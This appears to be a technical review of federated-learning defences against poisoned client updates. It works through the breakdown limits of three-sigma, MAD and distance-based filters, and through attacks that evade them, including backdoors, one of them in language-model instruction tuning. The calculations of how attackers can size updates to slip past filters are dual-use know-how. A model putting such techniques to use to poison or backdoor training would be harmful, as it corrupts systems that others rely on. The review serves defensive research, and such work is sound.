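Zhong and Wang call the selection of clients Multi-Krum, although Krum counts only the distances to a client's nearest neighbours. In their pseudocode, the servers keep the clients with the largest total distances, which would select the outliers. The accompanying explanation describes the reverse, and the reported accuracy would be hard to explain if the servers had kept the outliers.

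The three-sigma step is meant to catch attackers who get past the distance test by changing only a few coordinates. In a model with 7,850 parameters whose honest values vary independently with standard deviation σ, an attacker who sends the honest mean but moves one coordinate by 88σ is no further from the honest clients than they are from one another.

### What the Pauta step can remove

In PROFL's protocol, the Pauta step takes ⌈n/2⌉ values per coordinate, where n is the number of clients. The experiments use 20 clients, so the step tests ten values. No value among ten can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean, so the step can't reject anything, in any coordinate or any round. The attacker who moved one coordinate by 88σ would pass, as would one who moved it by any larger amount. Zhong and Wang don't report this result, which is this report's own calculation.

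The pseudocode can also be read another way, because it lists the values of all n clients when it sorts the gradients by coordinate. If the servers test all twenty values, they can remove at most two. Removing two would hardly affect the result, because the next step takes the median. If they are the two largest, the median moves by one position in the sorted list, from halfway between the tenth and eleventh values to halfway between the ninth and tenth.

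Under the protocol as written, removing the Pauta step would leave every reported accuracy unchanged, so the results must come from the client selection and the median. If four or fewer of the ten remaining clients are attackers, the median stays within the range of the honest values, however extreme the attackers' values are. If six or more are attackers who agree on a value, the median is that value, and the Pauta step can't correct it. The smallest round in which the step could reject a value has 21 clients, of which it would test eleven.

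Zhong and Wang don't report an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. They attribute PROFL's success to accurately excluding poisoned gradients, but they don't say which step excludes them. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) cites evidence that combining a filter with a robust aggregation rule is particularly effective against poisoning, but PROFL would still combine the two without its Pauta step.

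### PROFL's results

Zhong and Wang trained a logistic regression model on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. They used only 6,000 training images from each dataset, a tenth of the total, which they shuffled and divided equally among twenty clients. Each client therefore had 300 images from the same distribution, and each batch contained 256 of them. Honest gradients should be very similar under these conditions, which makes poisoned ones easier to detect. Training ran for 1,000 rounds, and each result is an average of ten runs.

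In the targeted attack, the attackers tried to make the model misclassify one class, for example by labelling it as another. In the untargeted attack, they tried to lower overall accuracy. In both, they also altered a few coordinates, as in the 88σ example.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy measured on | Plain averaging | PROFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | Attacked class | 22.3% | 97.4% |
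| MNIST, untargeted | All classes | 46.5% | 92.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, targeted | Attacked class | 19.9% | 73.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | All classes | 43.5% | 82.5% |

These gains range from 39 to 75 percentage points. They are measured against averaging with no defence, although the paper's abstract presents them as improvements over similar privacy-preserving defences. Zhong and Wang don't state the attacker share for these four results. In a separate test with 50% attackers, PROFL reached about 92% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on Fashion-MNIST, while the accuracy of Krum, the trimmed mean and two encrypted defences fell as the number of attackers grew.

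The result at 50% can't be a general guarantee. If ten attackers all send the same poisoned gradient, their distances to the ten honest clients add equally to both groups' total distances, but the distances among the attackers are zero. The attackers therefore have smaller totals, and PROFL keeps all ten of them and no honest clients. The attackers in the experiment evidently didn't coordinate in this way.

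Eight attackers out of twenty could take over the result, again by the author's own calculation. Suppose honest coordinates vary independently and the attackers all send the same gradient, cσ from the honest mean in every coordinate. Per coordinate, the squared distance averages 2σ² between two honest clients and (1 + c²)σ² between an attacker and an honest client. In units of σ², an attacker's total squared distance to the other clients is therefore 12(1 + c²) per coordinate, and an honest client's is 11 × 2 + 8(1 + c²). The attackers have the smaller total when c² is below 4.5, or c is below about 2.1. With c near that limit, all eight enter the final ten and determine every median, so the combined gradient is off by about 2.1σ in every coordinate, compared with 0.85σ under plain averaging.

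### PBA: a test on distances

*A Privacy Robust Aggregation Method Based on Federated Learning in the IoT* proposes a defence called PBA. PBA compares two clients' updates coordinate by coordinate and gives each coordinate a code from 0 to 3. The code is 0 if the two values have the same sign and similar sizes, 1 if only their sizes differ much, 2 if only their signs differ, and 3 if both do. These codes take less computation than an exact Euclidean distance. The server then looks for outliers among the resulting distances.

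The coding stops attackers from inflating a distance without limit, because no coordinate can add more than 3 to it. But it also means PBA can barely detect the attack that PROFL's Pauta step is meant to catch. If an attacker copies an honest update and changes one coordinate to a million, its distance from every other client's update changes by at most 3, but if the server keeps the update, it adds the million to the total.

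The paper doesn't report which multiplier it used, so readers can't fully check its experiments against the finite-sample limits. It also doesn't specify whether the server pools the distances of all pairs or first computes one score per client. Twenty clients form 190 pairs, and a single attacker belongs to 19 of them, exactly 10%. If that attacker is equally far from everyone, a pooled three-sigma test keeps all 19 distances. With one score per client, the same test would keep two equally distant attackers.

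PBA's designers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with twenty clients. Some attackers sent random numbers from a normal distribution, and others trained on images with reversed labels, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. When two attackers sent random numbers, PBA's accuracy was almost as high as the 88% it reached without an attack. With six, its accuracy fell markedly, while Krum and UBAR, a rule that tests updates on training examples, held up better.

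The good result with two attackers suggests either that the multiplier was below three or that two random updates among twenty did little harm. The multiplier would have to be below 1.53 to remove six attackers with equal scores. The paper also describes a label-reversal test with 60% attackers, although its set-up lists only 0%, 10% and 30%. PBA still converged in that test, but to a much lower accuracy. The paper concludes that PBA is unsuitable for systems with many Byzantine clients, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

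### VBOR: a cut-off at one standard deviation

*Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (Xia, Tao and Li, 2020) uses a much lower cut-off. Its method, Variance Based Outlier Removal (VBOR), keeps only the gradients within one standard deviation of the mean. The threshold is self-estimated because VBOR computes both the mean and the standard deviation from all the submitted gradients.

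At k = 1, attackers who agree on an extreme value avoid rejection only if they make up at least half of the round. Xia and colleagues tested one, two and three Byzantine machines out of eight, and nine out of 32, so VBOR can remove crude attackers in all of their reported set-ups. A three-sigma cut-off would have failed in all of them against attackers who agreed on an extreme value, because it can never reject anything with eight machines, and nine out of 32 (28%) is too large a share for it to reject.

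The low cut-off also removes honest gradients. If σ is computed with n in the denominator, the squared distances from the mean have an average of exactly σ². Unless every gradient is equally far from the mean, at least one must lie beyond one standard deviation, so the filter removes one or more gradients in almost every round, with or without an attack. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that VBOR may discard honest gradients and expect it to converge more slowly than their other method, FABA, which removes the most distant gradient one at a time but needs an estimate of the number of attackers. They also suggest raising the cut-off when there are few attackers.

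In the experiments, Byzantine machines sent random noise, trained on randomly labelled data, or replaced one coordinate of an honest gradient with a random value. VBOR's best accuracy with eight machines, shown in the table, is typical for MNIST.

| Attack | 1 of 8 Byzantine | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.11% | 99.07% | 99.13% |
| Random labels | 99.09% | 99.04% | 99.10% |
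| One coordinate changed | 98.87% | 98.64% | 98.35% |

Accuracy barely changed under the first two attacks and fell by about half a percentage point under the third. In the random-noise test with 32 machines, training with VBOR took about 3,200 seconds, compared with 11,600 for Krum and 23,100 for a method based on the geometric median.

More careful attackers could exploit the low cut-off. Consider a single coordinate in a large round where honest values are normal and 37.5% of the values (three in eight) come from attackers. By the masking formula, the attackers can all send a value 2σ above the honest mean without being removed. The limits then run from −0.5σ to 2σ around the honest mean, so the filter discards about a third of the honest values, nearly all of them on the low side. The average of the remaining values is about 1.2σ too high, compared with 0.75σ without any filter. This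 calculation is also the report author's own, and Xia and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

### "Kick Bad Guys Out": a three-sigma rule at half a sigma

The workshop version of *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that Han and colleagues published in February 2026 calls their defence CustodianFL. It has two stages, so that it doesn't interfere with training when nobody is attacking. The first stage compares the direction of each client's model with those of the previous global model and the client's previous submission. If any similarity falls below a limit, the server activates the second stage, which applies the three-sigma filter. The server always activates the second stage in the first round, when there is nothing to compare with.

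The three-sigma stage scores clients by their distance from the previous global model, and its threshold uses a multiplier λ in place of k. The server computes the mean and standard deviation from the same round's scores, with n − 1 as the divisor in the standard deviation. In the default experiment with ten clients, no score can exceed the mean by more than 2.85 standard deviations, so with λ = 3 the server could never remove a client.

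Han and colleagues tried six values of the multiplier λ from 0.5 to 3, with four attackers among ten clients, and found that 0.5 worked best. They don't use 3 as their default. A low value worked best, as expected, because four attackers with equally extreme scores lie only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a multiplier of 1.5 or more misses all of them. Over 100 rounds at λ = 0.5, the server identified all 400 random-weight submissions and removed no honest ones.

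No honest clients were rejected because the extreme attackers raise both the mean and the standard deviation of the scores. With four of them in the round, the six honest scores are about 0.77 standard deviations below the mean, while the cut-off at λ = 0.5 is half a standard deviation above it. The same increase hides attackers from a three-sigma cut-off. Han and colleagues' theorem allows as many as 70% false rejections at λ = 0.5. In a round without extreme attackers, the server would remove about 31% of honest clients if their scores were normally distributed. CustodianFL relies on its opening stage to prevent this.

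For attackers who train on mislabelled data, Han and colleagues raise λ to 2. They describe this as a tighter limit, although it is looser than 0.5. A limit of 2 can work in their experiment because only one of the ten clients is an attacker. If two attackers had equally extreme scores, they would lie 1.90 standard deviations above the mean, and the filter would keep both.

The next table compares the designs with the finite-sample limits, assuming that the attackers' values or scores are all equal and extremely far from the honest ones, and that PBA uses one score per client. CustodianFL's distances use n − 1, and the others use n.

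| Design | Values tested | Attackers among them | Greatest distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Cut-off | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROFL | 10 | 1 | 3.00 | 3 | No |
| PBA | 20 | 2 | 3.00 | Not reported | Only if the cut-off is below 3 |
| PBA | 20 | 6 | 1.53 | Not reported | Only if the cut-off is below 1.53 |
| VBOR | 8 | 3 | 1.29 | 1 | Yes |
| VBOR | 32 | 9 | 1.60 | 1 | Yes |
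| CustodianFL | 10 | 4 | 1.16 | 0.5 | Yes |
| CustodianFL, mislabelled data | 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 2 | Yes |

None of the filters with confirmed removals uses a three-sigma cut-off, so the 99.7% figure that made that rule attractive doesn't apply to them.

### The attacks the designers tried

The experiments show that these defences can protect training from large, crude deviations, which makes them useful against faults and careless attackers. A machine that sends noise, a client with scrambled labels or an attacker who submits random weights can ruin a plain average. VBOR and CustodianFL handled such clients even when they made up more than a third of the clients in a round.

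None of the attacks explained in the PROFL, PBA, VBOR and CustodianFL papers sizes its poisoned values to fit inside the threshold. PROFL's attackers come closest, because they keep their whole gradient near the honest ones, but this evades the distance test and not the three-sigma limits. Zhong and Wang cite *A Little Is Enough*, an attack that stays within the range of honest values, but don't list it among the attacks they tested. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* names that attack alongside Min-Max and Min-Sum, which optimise poisoned updates to get past robust aggregation rules.

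Xia and colleagues assume that attackers have full knowledge of the system, because outlier removal "can easily filter" attackers who lack it. Yet none of their three attacks uses this knowledge. For example, a machine that sends random noise does not adjust the noise to the filter's cut-off.

CustodianFL's main experiments used random weights, weights of zero, mislabelled data and an attempt to replace the global model with a poisoned one. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *FedSecurity*, a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, define a further attack that CustodianFL's score can't detect. If the global model is w and a client's honest training produces wᵢ, the attacker submits

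w + (w − wᵢ)

This reverses the client's step but leaves its length unchanged, so the poisoned model is as far from w as the honest one and gets the same score. If four of ten clients do this and the honest clients agree on the direction, the average step is a fifth as long as it would be without the attack. The workshop paper doesn't include this attack in its main comparisons.

To save computation, CustodianFL by default compares only the second-to-last layer of each model. In the network used for most experiments, that layer has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. This leaves another gap, because an attacker who trains that layer honestly and poisons the others would be scored as honest.

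Han and colleagues also describe a version for adaptive attackers, who observe the defence and adjust to it. This version compares whole models by their distance from an estimate that the server makes with Krum from the current round's submissions, which attackers can't see in advance. A reversed step should stand out more clearly there, provided the estimate is close to the honest models. When 40% of clients were attackers, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, with both ten and thirty clients. However, Han and colleagues don't explain how their attackers adapted, and the work they cite on adaptive attacks is about reconstructing clients' private data, not poisoning a model. The result therefore can't establish whether CustodianFL withstands an attacker who aims just below the cut-off.

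*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) specifies an adaptive attack. Its defence, MESAS, computes six measures for each client's model, including its distance and angle from the global model and the variance of its parameters. It applies four statistical tests to each measure, including the three-sigma rule. If a test finds something suspicious, the server divides the clients into two clusters, removes the smaller one and repeats the process.

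In one experiment, nine of twenty clients planted a backdoor while matching the distances of honest models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a small pattern in an image triggers. Under plain averaging, it worked on 83.7% of the test images. With MESAS, it worked on 1.85%, the same as when the server averaged only the eleven honest clients' models.

The three-sigma rule was probably not responsible for this result. Nine attackers with the same value on a measure can lie at most 1.11 standard deviations from the mean of twenty values, and these attackers had deliberately made their distances look normal. Three of the other tests compare the values above the median with those below it, so they are better suited to detecting a large group. MESAS includes the three-sigma rule to catch isolated extreme values that those tests may miss. The rule can detect such a value because a single value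 among twenty can lie up to 4.36 standard deviations from the mean.

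## Attackers' experiments with updates that stay inside the threshold

Few of the attackers in the designers' experiments adjusted their updates to the filter. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced an attack in which they do. In each coordinate, every attacker sends the mean of the honest updates shifted by z standard deviations. The attackers don't need to see any honest updates, because they can estimate the mean and standard deviation by first training normally on their own data. This works well if all clients have similar data.

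Baruch and colleagues chose z, the attackers' distance from the mean in standard deviations, to defeat rules based on the median. If a few honest values lie further out than the attackers' value, the attackers and those honest clients form a majority, and the median lands on the attackers' value. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, two such honest clients are enough, which allows a z of about 1.75 if honest values are normally distributed. Even an attacker with almost half of the clients therefore has no reason to approach a three-sigma cut-off.

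### How much damage small shifts do

The experiments divided the training data among 51 clients, 12 of which (24%) were attackers in most tests. For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues used 20% attackers and z = 1. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The falls in accuracy below are relative to that figure, since accuracy can't drop by 66 percentage points from 59.6%. The Bulyan rule uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then averages the values nearest the median.

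| Aggregation rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attack. If a fifth of the clients shift their values by σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ. Krum uses a single client's update, so whenever it picks a poisoned one, the model's update shifts by the full σ in every coordinate. The version of the trimmed mean in these tests averages the values nearest the median. With ten attackers among 51 clients, it averages 31 values, and if all ten poisoned values are among them, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 32%.

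*FedDefender* (2023) also found that existing server-side defences did worse against this attack than no defence. In *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024), Krum and the trimmed mean lost much of their accuracy on MNIST with 30% attackers and z = 1.5, but the paper's own method did not.

Baruch and colleagues also shifted every client's values by the same number of standard deviations, so that no unshifted values would dilute the effect. A shift of 0.5σ cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST. They explain that clients agree more closely on an easy task, which leaves attackers less room to alter values.

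A threshold based on the standard deviation gives attackers more room when honest clients disagree. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) notes that the standard deviation in a coordinate is often larger than the mean, so a small z can reverse the sign of many coordinates. If honest values average −0.10 with a standard deviation of 1, moving the average by 0.2σ changes it to +0.10. With the standard deviation of 0.016 from the five-client example, the same attack would move the average by only 0.003.

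### What a three-sigma filter would do

A three-sigma filter would have kept all of these poisoned updates. With 20% attackers and z = 1, the combined mean is 0.2σ above the honest mean and the combined standard deviation is 0.98σ, so the attackers' values are only 0.82 standard deviations from the combined mean. The filter would remove almost nothing and behave like plain averaging, so it should also lose about 28% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is an inference, because Baruch and colleagues didn't test a three-sigma filter. Limits set from trusted data wouldn't help either, because the poisoned values are only one standard deviation from the honest mean.

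Lowering the multiplier doesn't help either. The table gives the author's own calculation for a large round with normally distributed honest values and 20% attackers at z = 1. It assumes the server estimates the limits from all the values and filters once.

| Multiplier k | Honest values rejected | Poisoned values rejected | Shift of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 0.20σ |
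| 3 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.21σ |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0% | 0.25σ |
| 1 | 34% | 0% | 0.38σ |
| 0.8 | 44% | 100% | 0.16σ |

At k = 1, VBOR's cut-off, the filter nearly doubles the shift because it discards mostly low honest values. At k = 0.8 it finally removes every poisoned value, along with 44% of the honest ones. This undoes only a fifth of the attackers' original shift, because the poisoned values pulled the filter's limits upwards and the remaining honest values still average 0.16σ too high.

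Attackers can also plant a backdoor without leaving the limits. Baruch and colleagues trained the model to output a chosen class whenever an image had a small bright square in the corner, while keeping each parameter within z standard deviations of the estimated mean. With 12 attackers and z = 0.2, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images with the square under the three robust rules, but on only 7.3% under plain averaging. In an MNIST test with z = 1 and more weight on the backdoor, it worked on every image with the square under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images was still 95.6%, almost the same as without an attack, so the server's operator would have had little reason to suspect one. A three-sigma filter would have kept those updates too.

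### Attacks fitted to the defence

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* introduced a more general framework, in which the attacker looks for the largest shift that the defence will accept instead of fixing its size in advance. Two of the attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, take their limits from the distances between honest updates. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) explains that a Min-Max update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The total distance from a Min-Sum update to the honest updates is no larger than the largest such total for any honest update.

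If a filter scores clients by their summed distances and keeps the most distant honest client, then whatever its multiplier, it must also keep Min-Sum attackers who all send the same update. The permitted shift is also large enough to do harm. If honest coordinates vary independently with standard deviation σ, both attacks allow a shift of about σ in every coordinate by the author's own calculation, the same size as the shift in the 2019 CIFAR-10 experiment.

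*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* includes an attack called Mimic, in which the attackers copy an honest client whose update varies a lot. The server can't reject the copies based on their values without also rejecting the original, but accepting them gives that client's data far too much weight.

In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Zhao, Shi and colleagues tested BAPerturb, an attack that adapts to the boundary between the updates a defence accepts and those it rejects or gives less weight. It starts from updates near that boundary and changes their direction in a similar way over many rounds. They compared it with six older attacks against plain averaging and twelve defences. For CIFAR-10, they trained for 2,000 rounds, sampling a tenth of the 1,000 clients in each round. The table converts the paper's error rates to accuracy,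 and random guessing would give 10%.

| Aggregation on CIFAR-10 | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 32.0% | 47.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 16.5% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 54.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 26.4% | 88.7% | 25.4% | 16.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.0% | 28.3% | 26.6% | 10.0% |
| FLAME | 85.2% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 82.1% |

The most effective attack depended on the defence. BAPerturb did the most damage to the median and the trimmed mean, but all three older attacks were more effective against Multi-Krum. FLAME, which weakens the influence of suspicious updates, withstood all four. With plain averaging on MNIST, accuracy was about 95% to 96% under the older attacks and 28% under BAPerturb.

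The 32% for *A Little Is Enough* under plain averaging supports the inference about three-sigma filters if z was small enough for the updates to pass them. BAPerturb's 10% is harder to apply to these filters because plain averaging has no cut-off, so an attack adapted to it may use values that a three-sigma filter would reject. Zhao and colleagues don't state the share of attackers behind either figure, so the results can't be compared with the 10% breakdown point.

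### Coordinated attackers and a defence with a memory

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) showed that attackers can cooperate more closely by letting one server control them all. The malicious clients send their updates to the server, which simulates the defence, modifies the updates so that they are likely to pass, and returns them for submission. The server has information about which defence is in use but no access to honest updates.

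Some of the resulting values lie three to four estimated standard deviations from the mean, so this attack doesn't stay inside trusted three-sigma limits. A self-estimated filter would let the values through if there were enough of them. Suppose 10% of clients send values spread evenly between 3σ and 4σ above the honest mean. By the author's own calculation, these values raise the standard deviation to 1.42σ and the upper limit to about 4.6σ. They all pass and shift the average by 0.35σ, whereas trusted limits at 3σ would remove them.

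Shaaban and colleagues mainly attacked MUD-HoG, a defence that compares each client's updates with its past behaviour, and didn't test a three-sigma filter. With 10% attackers, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same share of attackers, one coordinating server kept accuracy below 35%, but when three servers each controlled some of the attackers, accuracy recovered to nearly 75%. With 30% attackers, training collapsed in both setups.

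The paper also proposes a defence in which the server predicts each client's next update from its previous updates and the change in the global model. The server averages the prediction errors over several rounds and checks whether the clients fall into one group or two. If there are two, it excludes the group with the larger errors and repairs the model using stored updates. With 45% attackers, the repaired model reached about 92% accuracy on MNIST and 85% on Fashion-MNIST. With 15% attackers, the repair took about 0.8 minutes, compared with about three minutes for retraining from scratch.

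Shaaban and colleagues' defence needs no multiplier k, and a large group of attackers can't hide from it by inflating a standard deviation. But it relies on attackers being less predictable than honest clients. FLDetector, an earlier defence, also checks for updates that are inconsistent with a client's history, and the BAPerturb attack reduced accuracy under FLDetector to 10% on CIFAR-10. Shaaban and colleagues haven't tested their defence against an attacker who knows how it works, and they leave more adaptive attackers to future work.

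### How many clients an attacker can control

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls at least a tenth of the clients, which may be unrealistic. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers in a large production system could control the updates of at most about 0.01% of clients, or about 0.1% if they can only tamper with the clients' data. Earlier studies of attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of clients.

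The paper's main example is Google's Gboard keyboard, which had about a billion installations. An attacker would need 250 million devices to control a quarter of them. Even 0.01% is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 each, before the attacker had modified or operated any of them. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of the devices, but would probably control the server too, in which case no filter on the server would help.

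Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients and sampled 25 to 50 in each round. At the shares of attackers they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point when the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding, which shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length. They also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers to see whether small shifts would build up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm-bounding fell by less than five points.

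The results for plain averaging are less clear because the paper gives two different figures for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. When 0.01% of clients send updates they have crafted, accuracy falls by ten percentage points according to the introduction, but by about two according to the results section. Neither figure is a good estimate for a three-sigma filter with few attackers in the round, because plain averaging accepts updates of any size and such a filter does not.

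The low shares depend on the assumption that attackers can't create large numbers of fake clients. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) reject that assumption in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They accept that compromising many genuine devices is too expensive, but point out that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop. Their opening experiment has one fake client for every five genuine ones, an attacker share of about 17%. Shejwalkar and colleagues would reply that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before it uses federated learning. The two groups therefore disagree largely about how well a server can verify that its clients are real.

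Xie, Fang and Gong also found that the updates from earlier attacks partly cancel out across rounds. On MNIST, two of these attacks reversed the direction of more than 35% to 40% of coordinates from one round to the next during much of training. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps pushing the model in one random direction and shrinks its updates when the defence seems to be blocking them. It broke eight defences without using any honest client's data or updates. Because it pushes consistently over time, it also defeats FLDetector, which is another reason to doubt that Shaaban and colleagues' defence would stop an informed attacker.

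Later studies have moved closer to production conditions in other ways. *BadSampler* (2024) tested an attack that tampers only with training, and kept to the practical ranges in *Back to the Drawing Board*. *XFED* (2026) tested attackers who didn't coordinate, in a simulation of 10,000 clients from which the server sampled 1% each round. Against a defence called SignGuard, *XFED*'s measure of attack impact rose from 22 when 5% of clients were attackers to 73 when 20% were. But 5% is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for such attacks.

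Their argument does not cover backdoors, because they studied only attacks on overall accuracy. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) examined clients that jointly train a language model to follow instructions. Poisoning 2% of the data on each affected client produced a backdoor that worked more than 70% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) found that a backdoor needs fewer compromised clients when the clients' data differ.

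Unlike a phone network, a federation of hospitals or banks may have only ten members, all of which take part in every round, so one compromised member makes up 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because these organisations have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. If those safeguards failed, a three-sigma filter applied to only ten values would add no protection.

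### The 10% limit in one round's sample

The breakdown point of 10% applies to the values in a single round, whereas estimates such as 0.01% are of the attackers' share of all clients. When the server samples clients at random, some rounds will have a higher share of attackers than the whole population does. Attackers reach the breakdown point with 2 clients in a round of 20, 5 in a round of 50 or 10 in a round of 100.

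The next table gives the author's own calculation of how many rounds out of 500, on average, would contain enough attackers if the server drew clients from a very large population.

| Attackers in the population | 20 clients per round | 50 clients per round | 100 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 304 | 284 | 274 |
| 5% | 132 | 52 | 14 |
| 1% | 8 | 0.07 | Less than 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | Less than 0.001 | Less than 0.001 |

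One such round may ruin the model, because the attackers can send a value of any size. Attackers who make up 1% of all clients are therefore dangerous when the server samples 20 clients per round, even though 1% is far below the breakdown point. With 50 clients per round, the same share would rarely cause a problem.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for choosing how many clients to sample each round. In one experiment, 15 of 150 clients (10%) were Byzantine and training lasted 500 rounds. To be 99% sure that no round contained too many attackers, the server had to sample at least 26 clients and use a rule that could tolerate 11 attackers among them (42%).

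A self-estimated three-sigma filter can't meet that requirement at any sample size, because its limit is no higher than the average share of attackers in a round. By the same formula, the server would have to sample about 75 clients per round for the same 99% assurance over 500 rounds if only 1% of clients were attackers, and about 520 if 5% were. Even then, the assurance would cover only values of unlimited size.

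Larger samples don't protect against updates that stay inside the threshold. If attackers shift their values by σ, the average shift per round over many rounds is σ times the attackers' share of the client population, whatever the sample size. The average shift is 0.05σ if attackers make up 5% of clients, and 0.0001σ if they make up 0.01%. Small samples only make the attack less regular. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) found that attacks with 10% malicious clients became less effective when the server sampled clients, because attackers didn't take part in every round.

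Sampling also makes it harder to recognise attackers from their history. Allouah and colleagues point out that when a server selects a few clients from a very large population, each may take part in only a limited number of rounds. Momentum and predictions based on a client's past updates must then work without a long record, so they are better suited to small federations in which the same clients return every round.

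## Comparisons with thresholds the attacker cannot stretch

A self-estimated three-sigma filter fails when 10% of clients are attackers, because the attackers' values help set its limits. Designers have tried four replacements for its mean and standard deviation: statistics that a minority can shift only by a limited amount, a profile learned before any attack begins, a reference computed from the server's own data, and a fixed range that each client must prove it has stayed within. All four prevent masking, but each still leaves attackers some other way to poison the training.

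### The median and the MAD

Suppose ten clients send these values for one coordinate:

0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.14, 100

The mean is 10.09 and the standard deviation is 31.6, so a three-sigma filter accepts anything between about −85 and 105. The attacker's value of 100 lies 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, which is the furthest any of ten values can be. The median is 0.10. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 99.9, and their median, the MAD, is 0.01. The attacker's value is therefore 9,990 MADs from the median. Raising it to a million would change neither the median nor the MAD.

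The MAD of normally distributed values is about 0.67σ, so statisticians usually multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable with σ. Here, three rescaled MADs give limits of about 0.056 and 0.144, which keep all nine honest values. Three raw MADs give limits of 0.07 and 0.13, which reject the honest value of 0.14.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) both have a breakdown point of 50%, so among ten clients it takes at least five attackers to move either one without limit. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) switches to a MAD threshold when the number of attackers is unknown, but applies it after training, to summaries of clients' prediction errors.

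Attackers who make up less than 50% of a round can still stretch the limits somewhat. The next table shows calculated results for a large round with normally distributed honest values, in which all attackers send the largest value that three rescaled MADs allow. The last two columns give the largest shift if the server used the median as the update and if it used trusted limits at 3σ.

| Attacker share | Largest value that passes | Shift with a MAD filter | Shift of the median | Shift with trusted limits |
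|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6σ | 0.36σ | 0.14σ | 0.30σ |
| 20% | 4.5σ | 0.89σ | 0.32σ | 0.60σ |
| 40% | 9.6σ | 3.8σ | 0.97σ | 1.2σ |

At 40%, the filter lets the average move about four times as far as the median, because it averages everything inside the limits, including the poisoned values.

Using the MAD also removes the protection that Chebyshev's inequality gives honest clients. Distant values hardly affect the MAD, so nearly half of the honest values can fall outside the limits, however large the multiplier. For example, if eleven of twenty honest clients send zero for a parameter because a rare word never occurs in their data, the MAD is zero and the filter rejects the other nine.

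### TinyGuard's fingerprints

*TinyGuard* applies a MAD threshold to one score per client. The server summarises each update in a short "fingerprint". This includes the update's length, each layer's share of that length, the mean, variance and skewness of the update's values, the fraction of values near zero, and the share of the total that comes from the largest values. A client's score is the distance between its fingerprint and the median fingerprint. The server removes clients whose scores exceed the median score by more than λ MADs, with λ usually between 2 and 3.

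The filter does not rescale the MAD, so the cut-off is stricter than it looks. At λ = 2.5, it would remove about 4.6% of honest clients if their scores were normally distributed, or about two in a round of 50. Yet the paper states that the filter removes no honest clients when there is no attack.

With 50 clients, 20% of them attackers, accuracy on MNIST averaged 96.7% over four attacks, compared with 95.9% for the trimmed mean and 75.8% for Krum. The attacks were random noise, reversed signs, updates multiplied by five and wrong labels. A separate test of the settings is harder to interpret, because accuracy for reversed signs on MNIST was 67.8%, compared with 95.3% in the main results. In that test, detection precision stayed at about 0.80 as λ rose from 2.5 to 10. If precision has its usual meaning, about one in five of the clients removed was honest.

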